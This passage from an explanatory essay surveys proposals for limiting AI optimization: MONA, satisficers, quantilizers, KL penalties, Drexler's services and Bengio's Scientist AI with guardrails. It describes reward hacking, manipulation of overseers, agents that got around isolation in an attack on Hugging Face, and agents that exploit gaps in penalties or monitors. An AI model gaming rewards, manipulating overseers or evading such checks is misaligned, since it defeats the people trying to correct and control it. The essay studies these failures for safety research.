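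In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to use MONA on the systems of the time, because the risks were limited and people could still catch most reward hacking. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, that advice seems outdated for the most capable agents. But MONA might not have prevented the break-in, since an agent that can attack another company within one step may not need a multi-step plan.

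### Letting the long-term goal back in

How well a next-step system performs depends on how far ahead its overseer can see. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce the overseer's approval and rank them roughly from safest to least safe. The table applies them to the ministry's planner.

| How the ministry decides what to approve | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Staff imagine finishing the project themselves after this step | They reject any plan they couldn't carry out |
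| Staff predict how useful the step will be if the planner continues | They reject good steps they can't understand |
| Staff ask stronger forecasters, such as traders betting on the result | The forecasters may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from cheating |
| Staff finish the project in a realistic simulation and score the result | The planner's step may nudge them into completing a hack |
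| The planner finishes the project in a simulation | It can use any hack that works in the simulation |
| Staff wait for the real result | The training is ordinary reinforcement learning again |

They demonstrated the danger of simulated results with the loan applications. They gave the summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the quality of that decision as the approval instead of judging the summary itself. The summarizing model soon learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the summary's tone again, this time to influence the frozen copy.

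Richard Ngo raised a more general objection to myopic training in 2020. Filan retells his example of an AI system that writes a book one paragraph at a time. After reading the first paragraph, the overseer imagines the finished book, which contains propaganda in favour of AI. The overseer approves the paragraph, either because the propaganda is persuasive or because the overseer notices only that the book will sell. Training thus rewards the system for starting a long manipulative plan, even though it gives credit for only one paragraph.

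A proof by Farquhar and colleagues partly supports Ngo. It shows that if the approval equals the best total reward a system could go on to earn, MONA leads to a policy that is optimal for the original long-term reward. Any flaw in that reward would then carry over into the approval, so approval that perfectly forecasts the reward brings back the incentives MONA is meant to remove.

Lindner replies to Ngo that training is unlikely to find such plans. He agrees that manipulation could earn the highest possible approval. But training improves a system through many small changes, and each change has to earn more approval than the alternatives. The first steps of a hack usually look pointless or odd to the overseer, so they earn less. He thinks Ngo starts with a system that is already planning to manipulate people and doesn't explain how training would produce one.

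Filan answered with a story in which small changes are enough. An AI system making chemicals happens to produce one that leaves people slightly woozy and pleased. The overseer foresees approving of it later, takes that as a good sign and approves now, so training pushes the system towards making stronger versions of the chemical. Filan admitted that the story was unrealistic, but it shows that Lindner's reply fails when the overseer can foresee a good score without seeing the bad way the system will achieve it.

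People who work through a plan step by step are less likely to make that mistake than a forecasting model that outputs only a number. The ministry's pharmacists might approve a drug order because they can explain how it would get pills to remote clinics. If they approved it because a model predicted fewer recorded deaths in year fifteen, they would be bringing the long-term target back into training, along with any fault in the records. But if they insist on an explanation, they will reject some orders that would have worked for reasons nobody understands. Lindner had no general answer to how much an overseer should rely on foresight other than their own.

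Heath began to test approval that comes from a model instead of a perfect formula. Using the camera game, he trained one model to predict honest play and another to predict hacking, then used the difference between their predictions as the approval. In the best such run, the system never hacked the game, but it did the job properly only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the original approval. He trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original experiment used about a million. Too little training may explain both the poor performance and the absence of hacking, because a system that has barely learned to push boxes has had little chance to learn to cheat.

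Developers also have to decide how long a step should be. Lindner would make it as long as possible without giving the system time to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. He suggests letting a research agent work for an hour and judging its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. The ministry might let a planner draft orders for a month before anyone reviewed them, because drafting orders doesn't spend any money. If the planner could sign the contracts itself, the ministry's staff would need to review each one first.

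## Systems that stop short of the maximum

A planner trained with MONA still looks for the step that will earn the most approval, so it tends to find any mistakes in its overseers' judgement. The ministry could reduce this risk by having the planner search less hard, because a flawed measure often tracks real benefit well at first and then stops.

Suppose the ministry scores a planner on how many patients its clinics record as finishing tuberculosis treatment. Under light pressure to raise this score, the clinics phone patients who have missed pills. Under heavier pressure, nurses record treatment as finished without checking, and clinics turn away homeless patients because those patients often drop out. Let *x* be the amount of pressure, 10*x* the measured score, and 10*x* − *x*² the real benefit.

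| Pressure (*x*) | Measured score | Real benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 16 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 |
| 8 | 80 | 16 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 | 120 | −24 |

The planner does the most good at a pressure of 5. By 12 its effect is worse than doing nothing, perhaps because patients who stop treatment early spread resistant strains. But the ministry sees only the measured score, so it can't tell when to stop.

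Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found a similar pattern in language models in 2023. They trained models on an imperfect copy of a reward and checked the results against the original. As Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso recount in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), performance on the original began to fall once training had moved the models too far from where they started. Researchers call this over-optimization.

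### Satisficers

A satisficer accepts any option that reaches a set threshold. For example, the ministry could tell its planner to accept any plan with a measured score of at least 50. The planner then has no need to look for a higher score, but it could still accept a plan that scores 120, even though that plan does harm.

In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the philosopher Stuart Armstrong argued that this gap makes satisficers about as dangerous as maximizers. A maximizer will do at least as well, on average, as a satisficer with the same goal in the same position. So if a satisficer has a plan that would reach its threshold, it could also reach the threshold by turning itself into a maximizer and letting the maximizer do the planning. This may be simpler if the original plan is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself, and nothing in the satisficer's rule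 counts against it.

A commenter on the post gave an example in which a satisficer would have to change. It needs to win an average of 9 paperclips on a game show. If it loses a coin toss, it gets 8. If it wins, the host offers it 9, and if it turns those down, it gets 10. The satisficer can predict that it would accept the 9, so it expects to win only 8.5 on average. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and average 9 overall, so the satisficer can meet its target by becoming a maximizer before the toss.

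The example works only because the target is above 8.5, the satisficer's average, and no higher than 9, the maximizer's average. With a target of 8.5, the satisficer could stay as it was. Armstrong's general argument shows only that a satisficer *may* build a maximizer, a weaker claim than his title. A satisficer's rule doesn't determine which acceptable plan it picks. If the planner takes the first acceptable plan it finds, an easy target will usually lead to an ordinary delivery schedule. As the target gets harder, fewer ordinary plans pass, and the chance of picking something drastic rises.

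Armstrong thought designers would need to ban satisficers from becoming or creating maximizers, and he called such a ban very tricky to write. It would have to cover a satisficer that rewrites itself, builds a new system or pays someone else to run one. It would also have to allow the harmless maximizers a satisficer needs, such as software that finds the shortest delivery route. Another commenter pointed out that a helper might keep gathering resources after the satisficer had reached its target. The helper might not even be a maximizer, since a factory that builds copies of itself could do enormous damage without being one.

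How the threshold is defined also matters. If the ministry asks for an *expected* 10,000 lives saved, the planner may accept a plan with a 1% chance of saving a million people and a 99% chance of saving nobody. Requiring a 95% chance of saving at least 10,000 people would rule out that gamble, but it wouldn't rule out building a maximizer to meet the target.

Armstrong (2015), in *Creating a satisficer*, tried to build restraint into how a system is chosen. In the AI researcher Jessica Taylor's reading of his scheme, one maximizer designs a system to pursue a goal *u*. Other maximizers, which give *u* a little weight and some unrelated goal *v* much more, then decide whether to accept it. The designer therefore has to produce a system that achieves a lot of *u* while barely affecting *v*. Taylor questioned whether maximizing *u* under that condition would be safe.

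### Quantilizers

Taylor's own proposal, the quantilizer, chooses at random among acceptable plans. She presented it at a 2016 workshop while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of the problem, a maximizer that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a trusted source of plans, such as the plans that experienced health officials might write. It then works as follows:

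1. Draw a large number of plans from the trusted source.
2. Rank them by expected score.
3. Keep the top fraction *q*, for example the top 1%.
4. Pick one of those at random.

If *q* is 1, the system imitates the officials. As *q* gets smaller, the system behaves more like a maximizer that can choose only from the plans officials might write.

The random choice limits how much harm the system can do. Let *p*(*a*) be the probability that the source produces plan *a*, and let *h*(*a*) be the harm the plan would cause, which is never below zero. The quantilizer picks each plan in the top fraction with probability *p*(*a*)/*q* and every other plan with probability 0. So its probability of picking a plan, *Q*(*a*), is never more than *p*(*a*)/*q*, and

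Σ *Q*(*a*) · *h*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*p*(*a*)/*q*) · *h*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × Σ *p*(*a*) · *h*(*a*)

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most the source's expected harm divided by *q*. Suppose one in every million plans that officials might write would cause a disaster, and *q* is 0.01. The chance of disaster is then at most 0.000001/0.01, or one in 10,000. Imagine drawing a million plans, one of them disastrous. If the disastrous plan has the highest score, a maximizer will certainly pick it. The quantilizer picks at random from the top 1%, which is 10,000 plans, so it has only a one in 10,000 chance of picking the disastrous one.

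This can work even if the ministry doesn't know which plan is disastrous or what kind of disaster to expect. But the plans must be as safe when the system carries them out as when officials do. A slightly large drug order does little harm when one official places it, yet thousands of copies of the system placing such orders on the same day could use up the available supply.

### Many steps and rare cures

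The guarantee covers only one choice. If the planner chooses afresh every month, a disaster that depends on several choices can become much more likely. Suppose a disaster requires three particular decisions in a row, and officials would make each with a probability of 1%. The chance that they make all three is one in a million. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could make each decision 100 times more likely, and therefore certain, if it was among the best-scoring 1% that month, so the disaster could also be certain.

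Over *n* choices, the bound on such a disaster is the source's risk divided by *q*ⁿ. For 180 monthly choices, the bound lets the risk grow by a factor of up to 10³⁶⁰, which is effectively no limit. To keep the overall factor at 100, the ministry would need to set *q* at about 0.975 each month, so the planner could reject only the worst-scoring 2.5% of plans. Disasters that take a single bad month are less of a problem. If the officials' risk is one in a million each month, the quantilizer's risk over fifteen years is at most 180 × 1/10,000, or 1.8%.

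The ministry could instead have the planner quantilize once, over complete fifteen-year strategies, and keep the factor at 100. But each strategy would have to describe how to respond to every closed factory and new strain, so Soares's objection about plans too large to write down applies. It would also be hard to collect enough trusted examples of how officials would act over fifteen years.

A quantilizer is also limited when a problem is beyond the people it imitates, because it can pick only plans they might produce. If one official in 200 would come up with a plan that cures a disease, and that plan scores highest, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will pick it half the time. If only one official in a billion would come up with it, the chance is one in ten million. The ministry could raise that chance by lowering *q* to one in a billion. But if a plan drawn from the officials has a one-in-a-million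 risk of disaster, the bound on the quantilizer's risk would then be 1,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

So a quantilizer is most useful when good plans are much more common than disastrous ones. That is probably true of plans for delivering pills, but much less likely for plans to end ageing. It might also be true of drug design if the source produced molecules instead of strategies. A program could propose millions of molecules, and the quantilizer could pick from the best-scoring 1% for chemists to test. The program wouldn't need to resemble a person, but dangerous molecules would have to be rare among its proposals.

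### The penalty that developers use

Language model developers already use a related safeguard. They start with a *base model*, which has learned to predict text. They then train it by reinforcement learning to produce answers that score well, often according to a second model that predicts people's ratings. To stop it from exploiting mistakes in those scores, they subtract a penalty for straying from the base model. The trained system aims to maximize

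E[*R*(*y*)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀), where KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(*y*) · log(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*))

Here *R*(*y*) is the score of answer *y*, π₀(*y*) is the base model's probability of giving that answer, and π(*y*) is the new system's. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero when the two systems assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows quickly if the new system often gives answers that the base model almost never gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

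*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the probabilities that maximize this total:

π\*(*y*) ∝ π₀(*y*) × exp(*R*(*y*)/β)

The best possible system therefore multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the score, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the base model proposes an ordinary delivery plan about 90% of the time, a better plan 10% of the time, and a plan to falsify the clinics' records one time in a million. The plans score 1, 2 and 10 respectively, but falsifying the records has no real benefit.

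| Penalty strength | Ordinary plan | Better plan | Falsified records | Average real benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no training | 90% | 10% | 0.0001% | 1.10 |
| β = 2 | 84.5% | 15.5% | 0.008% | 1.15 |
| β = 1 | 76.3% | 23.0% | 0.7% | 1.22 |
| β = 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.1% | 97.6% | 0.04 |

With a moderate penalty the system can improve, but with a weak one it falsifies records almost every time. This is an example of Marklund and colleagues' result that some penalty strength works. The ministry would have to measure the real benefit to find that strength, because the average score keeps rising as β falls.

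With *q* at 0.01, a quantilizer can't make any plan more than 100 times as likely as it was under the source. But in the table, the KL penalty with β at 0.5 makes falsification almost a million times as likely, because its score is so high. An upper limit on the score would also limit this increase.

### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues studied what happens when scores can be extremely wrong, treating each score as the sum of an answer's real value and an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, as with losses in financial markets. A bell curve is *light-tailed*. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are heavy-tailed, a system can get an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL penalty while being no more useful than the base model.

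It can do this by giving a few wildly overrated answers. Suppose the base model's answers are overrated by more than *t* points with probability 1/*t*³. A new system could answer as the base model does 99% of the time and otherwise give answers overrated by more than 1,000 points. This would raise its average score by at least about 10 points, for a KL divergence of about 0.15. If it instead gave answers overrated by more than a million points once in 100,000 times, the average would still rise by at least about 10 points, but the divergence would fall to about 0.0003. Almost all its answers would be the same quality as the base model's.

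The result is better when errors are light-tailed and unrelated to real value. Loosening the penalty then makes answers steadily more useful, without limit if usefulness itself has no limit. But in practice, errors and real value are probably related. Gao and his colleagues saw usefulness fall even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined seemed to be light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the features that lead a reward model to overrate an answer often also make the answer worse.

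They tested two open reward models by sampling thousands of answers and searching for strings that scored unusually well. They found no clear sign that the scores had heavy tails. Using the best string they found 1% of the time would have raised the average score by only 0.026 points, with a KL divergence of 13.35. However, they could search only a tiny share of the possible strings, and later reward models might make worse errors. They also note that training may not lead a system to such a loophole even when one exists.

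Capping the score would prevent this failure but could create another. A stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to keep a large loss from becoming a ruinous one. The tuberculosis planner might likewise treat a bad outbreak and a national epidemic the same if both earned the lowest possible score.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed penalizing a system for ending up in unusual situations instead of for choosing unusual actions. According to Kwa and colleagues, KL divergence has the same weakness when used for this penalty. This weakness also appears when a system picks at random from all answers above a very high score, which is close to how a satisficer or a quantilizer works. The quantilizer's bound on harm would still hold, but its plans might be no more useful than the source's.

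### When the base model is only an imitation

Even a perfectly measured penalty keeps a system close only to the base model, which imitates people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why this may not be close enough. Suppose the ministry's officials would never falsify records, but the base model is uncertain about this and assigns falsification a small probability. A system that falsifies records exactly as often as the base model incurs no penalty, even though its KL divergence from the officials themselves would be infinite.

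The difference matters most in new situations. A careful imitator that has never seen officials respond to a cyberattack on the drug supply has to keep many possible responses open, especially simple ones such as "once this happens, do whatever earns the highest score". Cohen and colleagues prove that a system can therefore wait for an easily described event that has never happened before and then start to maximize its reward. The lifetime KL penalty for this depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the event and the goal, and both descriptions can be short. It doesn't depend on how long the system then goes on maximizing, so over a long programme a one-off penalty could allow years of extra reward.

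More data from trusted people would help surprisingly little. The imitator would have seen more kinds of event, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous amounts of training data.

The proof assumes an ideal form of prediction that no real system can achieve. To test whether the proof matters in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent with a penalty for deviating from the language model Mixtral-8x7B. The base model still gave some probability to simple behaviour, and the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic, and say that systems at the time were too weak to show the exact failure they predict.

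They suggest replacing the imitator with one that asks for help when it is uncertain what a person would do. During the cyberattack, the planner would have to ask an official instead of treating every possible response as slightly acceptable. This avoids the problem in theory, but the method needs far too much computation to run as designed, so nobody could test it properly in 2024. Asking for help would also slow the planner most in emergencies. The ordinary penalty was still the standard starting point in 2026, when *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* set out the penalty's formula.

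### Limited tasks and side effects

In Yudkowsky's idea of a task-limited AI, people would give the system a series of tasks, each limited in time, scope and effort, and the system would check with them when it was unsure what they meant. It would also use "mild optimization", which means doing a job adequately without trying to raise its score further. The ministry might ask it to supply 200 named clinics this quarter, with a set budget and an approved list of suppliers. The time and budget limits are easy to state, but mild optimization still needs a precise rule, and satisficing and quantilizing are two attempts at one. Yudkowsky thinks such a system would still be hard to make safe, but easier than one that pursues open-ended goals of its own.

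Other researchers have tried to penalize side effects directly. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) look for a general definition of "low impact", so that a powerful AI would not change the world extensively even if people gave it a badly chosen goal. A designer could penalize the system for every difference between the world with its action and the world without it. But curing tuberculosis is meant to change the world a lot. Cured patients will take jobs, have children and vote, and a penalty that counted all of this might stop the programme. It might even give the system a reason to undo its success, for instance by letting cured patients die of something else. The ministry could exempt the effects it wants, but it would then have to list them, which would make the penalty much less appealing as a safeguard against incomplete lists.

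### Whether language models stop at a target

Telling a language model when to stop doesn't guarantee that it will. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, on four simple games. Each model played each game ten times, with 100 steps per run. The models received the rules, a full record of their earlier moves and a separate reward for each objective.

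Both models could usually keep a single quantity close to a target. They did much worse at keeping two quantities near their targets, a task like keeping a clinic's stocks of two drugs near 100 packs each. In one run, GPT-4o mini managed both quantities well for 41 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 200 above its target. In another, it began increasing the amount it added by 5 at nearly every step, and the second quantity ended almost 11,000 above its target of 100.

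In a third game, the models could divide 10 units between two objectives at each step, with smaller rewards for each extra unit and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it gave all of them to the first objective, which finished with a total of 1,076 to the second's 154. A hint about balancing the two improved results but didn't prevent every failure. In the fourth game, which involved harvesting a resource that grows back, Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much and GPT-4o mini took too little.

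Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models tended to drift into behaving like "runaway optimisers". The models did drift, but they were not maximizing their rewards. Near the end of the worst run, GPT-4o mini was earning about 300 points per step for its additions and losing more than 100,000 for overshooting the target. A competent maximizer would have stopped immediately. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations, including a habit of copying earlier moves and a default towards maximizing that the models picked up in training. Copying fits the worst run well, because the model's additions went up by fives in a regular pattern.

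The experiments don't show how common these failures are, because the paper presents selected runs without overall failure rates. *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) reports that some runs succeeded throughout, and that models that went wrong usually didn't recover. Both models were small and are now old, and much stronger models might do better.

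*SimulCost* (2026) tested a more practical kind of stopping by having language models choose settings for physics simulations. Every attempt uses computing time, so a model should stop once its result is accurate enough. Some models reached a good enough result early but kept looking for the best one, even though their instructions explained that every attempt added to the total computing time. Others chose far more precision than the task needed. Some stopped too soon, accepting the first result that met the accuracy test without noticing that it had taken a suspiciously large amount of computing time. These failures suggest poor judgement about what counts as enough more than a general drive to maximize.

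Letting a model set its own target may make matters worse. Pihlakas and colleagues cite slot-machine experiments by Seungpil Lee and colleagues, in which language models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own target amounts and bet sizes.

The ministry would therefore do better to enforce simple limits outside the model. Its ordering software could reject any order that would take a clinic's stock above 120 packs, even if the model had started adding 5 packs to every order. That works for stock, which the software can count. A target like "enough lives saved" would be much harder to enforce, because the software would have to rely on the same records that the planner might learn to inflate.

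## Services, question-answering systems and non-agentic predictors

The ministry's planner needs a cap on orders because it can place them. Some researchers would rather build systems that never act, or that do one small job and then stop. If such systems could do most of the thinking behind a drug programme, premise 2 of the pessimistic case would be false, because only the ministry would be pursuing a result over fifteen years.

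### Tools that leave the action to people

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". According to LessWrong's *Tool AI*, he agreed that a highly capable agent would be dangerous but thought that nobody needed to build one. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post that reprints part of his critique, gives the example of Google Maps, which plans routes far better than Karnofsky can but only displays them, leaving him to do the driving. He accepted that someone could fit a utility function to the software's behavior, as Shah later did with the twitching robot, but the software does not act to maximize that function.

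A tool and an agent can both start by calculating which action would score best. The agent then takes that action, while the tool shows the action's likely results and some alternatives. A health ministry's tool might show three ways to supply its clinics, with the cost and the likely number of missed treatments for each, and a pharmacist would pick one. AlphaFold is also a tool in this sense.

Readers of the critique replied that people often want more than directions, which is why they take taxis. They added that people can easily judge driving directions but might follow a long plan for something important without understanding it. Karnofsky acknowledged that someone could turn a tool into an agent fairly easily.

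### When the best answer is an agent

The forum essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a fictional language model with no goals, no memory between questions, no wish to improve itself and only about ten seconds of coherent thought at a time. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it names two online shops. When he asks for a better way, it replies with a few lines of code that would prompt the model for a list of ideas, prompt it to write a program for each, and run every program.

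The essay counts this code as an agent because it has a goal and a routine for pursuing it. The model could write it without a secret motive, just by identifying that letting a model run programs is a good way to get things done. The essay concludes that the danger comes from a system's skill at finding answers that work, and that agents are often the most effective answer.

In the story told in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, the owner reads the code and doesn't run it. The essay concedes that an agent determined to get him to run it would have been harder to refuse. If he did run it, the programs might crash or order far too many paperclips. The essay also describes them spreading across the owner's computers, improving themselves and shutting down their less organized copies. This would require a long series of programs to work, even though the model knew almost nothing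 about the computers they would run on. One commenter complained that the essay started with an intuition and then built elaborate explanations around it.

The first step of the story is no longer speculative, though, because developers now routinely build agents by running a language model in a loop and giving it access to other software. If the ministry asked its tool how to keep clinics supplied during a flood, the honest answer might be to let a program place the orders. The ministry could refuse, but the program would probably be faster.

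### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that researchers had usually pictured advanced AI as a single mind pursuing goals. He proposed thinking of it as a growing collection of services, each delivering a bounded result using bounded time and resources. A Slate Star Codex review of the book uses Google Translate as an example. A future version might translate better than any person and still only translate.

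One service would develop new services. If the ministry needed a system to read a new kind of lung scan, the development service would build and test one on request. The collection could eventually do almost any task, so Drexler would say it had general intelligence, although no system in it would need a lasting goal.

He would organize a large undertaking roughly like this:

1. Several planning systems propose competing strategies.
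2. Other systems compete to find flaws in them.
3. People choose a strategy.
4. Separate systems carry out its tasks, each with its own budget and deadline.
5. Further systems check the results, and people revise the strategy.

The planners may have to think fifteen years ahead, but their work ends when they hand over their plans. How they are scored still matters. Suppose plan A would cure 1,000 extra patients but has a 40% chance of being accepted by ministers, while plan B would cure 600 and has a 90% chance. The expected number of cures is 400 for A and 540 for B, so a planner scored on patients actually cured would recommend B. It would score even higher if it frightened ministers into accepting A. Drexler would instead score each plan on what it is expected to achieve *if* ministers accept it. The planner would then recommend A and gain nothing from persuasion. He adds that competition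 between advisers may still favour those who tell clients what they want to hear.

Drexler returned to the subject in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. This weakened one of his arguments, that a single general system would be more complicated than a set of services. He thought most of his account still held, because developers were adapting general models to particular tasks and the models had learned a great deal without acting in the world.

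Drexler was less reassured by how easily language models take on roles. A model with no goals of its own can act out a character who wants to conquer the world, and may then start behaving like that character. He concluded that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought, and he expected people to build them. He still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a well-organized set of services.

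### Connecting the services

One objection to Drexler is that connected services might behave like one agent. He correctly replies that a collection of competing services has no single utility function, but such a collection can still accumulate resources.

Suppose a forecasting service estimates that clinics need 100 packs of a drug, and an ordering service adds 20% for safety. If the forecaster treats those 120 packs as a sign of demand, the next order will be 144. By the tenth round the ministry is ordering 619 packs, although neither service has a goal of building up stock. A pharmacist would soon notice the surplus, but only if she had been assigned to count the packs on the shelves.

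Drexler accepts a version of the objection. He expects tendencies such as gathering resources to emerge in the system as a whole, through something like evolution, even if every service has limited goals. Services that gain more customers and computing power will spread, whatever their designers intended.

Drexler is more confident that people can stop services from secretly cooperating. He would give them different abilities, knowledge and roles, have some compete to expose the others' mistakes, and keep critics from remembering earlier exchanges. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got around their isolation, which shows that such separation can fail in practice. But those agents shared a task, whereas the critics Drexler proposes would be rewarded for finding the planners' mistakes. The incident is therefore stronger evidence against relying on isolation than against relying on rivalry.

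### A scientist without goals

Yoshua Bengio thinks people can have the scientific benefits of AI without agents. He told TIME, in *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*, that a cure for cancer wouldn't be worth having if another version of the same AI might kill billions with bioweapons. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called the Scientist AI. Its *world model* generates theories that could explain the data and gives each a probability. Its *inference machine* uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

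Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, a way to act on the world, and goals. Their proposed Scientist AI would be intelligent, but it could do little except report probabilities, and it is meant to have no goals.

Suppose researchers give a new tuberculosis drug to animals and find slight signs of liver stress. One theory is that the drug is harmless and the result is a fluke. Another is that the drug builds up in the liver. The Scientist AI halves a theory's starting weight for each extra bit of information needed to state it, so simpler theories start with more weight. If the second theory takes two more bits to state than the first, it starts with a quarter of the first one's weight.

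| Theory | Probability before the test | Chance of this test result if true | Probability after the test | Patients who would suffer serious liver damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 80% | 15% | 60% | 1% |
| Builds up in the liver | 20% | 40% | 40% | 21% |

The system then averages over the theories:

P(damage | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(damage | theory) = 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.09

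A system that used only the more likely theory would estimate the risk at 1% instead of 9%. Real questions have far too many possible theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the sum over them. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried methods for this only on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than the leading language models.

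The Scientist AI could also suggest experiments, using a separate network that favours the more informative ones. The uncertainty between the two theories is about 0.97 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A test on liver tissue that points to the right theory 90% of the time would remove about 0.51 bits on average. Measuring how fast the drug kills bacteria would remove none if both theories predict the same speed. People would run the proposed experiments and add the results to the data.

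This network is the part of the design closest to an agent, since it picks actions for what they will achieve. It might propose leaving some patients untreated, or tampering with the source of the data, if that were the most informative experiment. Bengio and colleagues would screen its proposals for harm and rule out tampering. People would still have to decide which questions matter to patients, because the network chooses experiments only for the information they would provide.

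### Keeping goals out of training

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that language models can acquire goals nobody asked for in both stages of training, when they learn to imitate people's writing and when they later learn to earn people's approval. They propose changing both the data and the training.

If a company writes that its drug is safe, the data would record only that the company wrote this. The claim that the drug is safe would be a separate statement, and the system would have to estimate its probability. Measurements, proofs and the results of computer programs could enter the data as facts. The ministry could then ask whether a drug is safe and get an estimate of how likely that is, rather than text that resembles a company's press release. The paper sets out requirements for this relabelling but no finished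 method. It also assumes that the system will distinguish what is true from what people have claimed, even in fields where the data contain few confirmed facts. That assumption still has to be tested.

The training must also be *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never rewards or selects a predictor for what happens after people use its answers. The predictor learns only to explain a fixed set of data. The data for a future version can include later events, but only as ordinary observations. The ministry could unintentionally break this rule by trying several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts preceded the best quarter, because that would select for influence as well as accuracy.

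Even with clean training, a hidden goal might arise by chance. The 2026 paper limits the probability of this with a bound:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when all possible predictors are grouped by how well they fit the training objective. *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. If at most one predictor in a billion is dangerous in any group, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times more common, the risk is at most one in a million.

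Nobody has measured *C* or *R*. Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because they consider only disasters that require many coordinated errors or very large errors. If a disaster required a predictor to understate the danger in 20 separate answers, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the probability would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a single underlying error, such as treating a certain solvent as harmless, could cause all 20. The proof doesn't cover misuse, groups of predictors, mistakes caused by too little data, or the safety of agents built on top of a predictor.

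The 2025 paper made a simpler argument against hidden goals. A theory that contained one would take more bits to state, and ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less likely. This is hard to reconcile with the proof by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues that a rule like "once this happens, do whatever earns the highest score" can be very short. Such a rule could also fit past data perfectly, because the event has never happened. The Scientist AI is partly protected because it would give the rule only a small weight in an average, but the danger would return if an agent searched for plans that the predictor wrongly rated as harmless.

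### Predictions that change the outcome

Suppose clinics stockpile a drug whenever the ministry publishes a forecast above 50% for a shortage. If they stockpile, the chance of a shortage is 90%, and otherwise it is 10%. Forecasts of 10% and 90% would then both be accurate, so a predictor without any goal could still largely determine whether patients got their pills, depending on which forecast it gave.

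A predictor whose goal was a good record could also improve that record by steering users towards easy questions or making the world more predictable. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, mentions both possibilities, though its main argument is that agents outcompete tools.

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its answer. For the shortage, it would answer 10%, because the clinics wouldn't stockpile. In their 2026 design, the predictor instead forecasts the effect of publishing each possible answer. A separate program then chooses among the accurate answers using rules that people can read, and it should pick 10% because that is safer. If a warning would lead officials to prevent the shortage, there may be no accurate number to publish. The program can then release the closest one, and the ministry would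 probably welcome the warning even though preventing the shortage made it wrong.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

Bengio and colleagues accept that a short outer program could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, much as in Carlsmith's case of a planner queried every minute. They propose a *guardrail*, a copy of the Scientist AI that estimates the harm from each proposed action and blocks the risky ones. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes installing a software patch, and the predictor first forecasts the consequences. A guardrail should also block the paperclip code, since nobody can say what its programs would do.

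The 2026 paper compares the odds of harm with and without the action. If an order would raise the chance of a national shortage from 1% to 4%, the odds would go from 1/99 to 4/96, about a fourfold increase. A guardrail that let the odds at most double would block that order. It would allow an order that raised the chance from 1% to 1.1%, but 1,000 orders that each added an independent 0.1% risk would together create a 63% chance of a shortage. A guardrail therefore has to evaluate each order together with the ones before it. The paper's main result treats sufficient strictness as a condition for safety and doesn't establish that an accurate guardrail would meet it.

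An agent could also search for actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates. Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which should make such actions harder to find. Because someone could steal the system and remove the guardrail, they also call for security measures and laws.

### What LawZero has published

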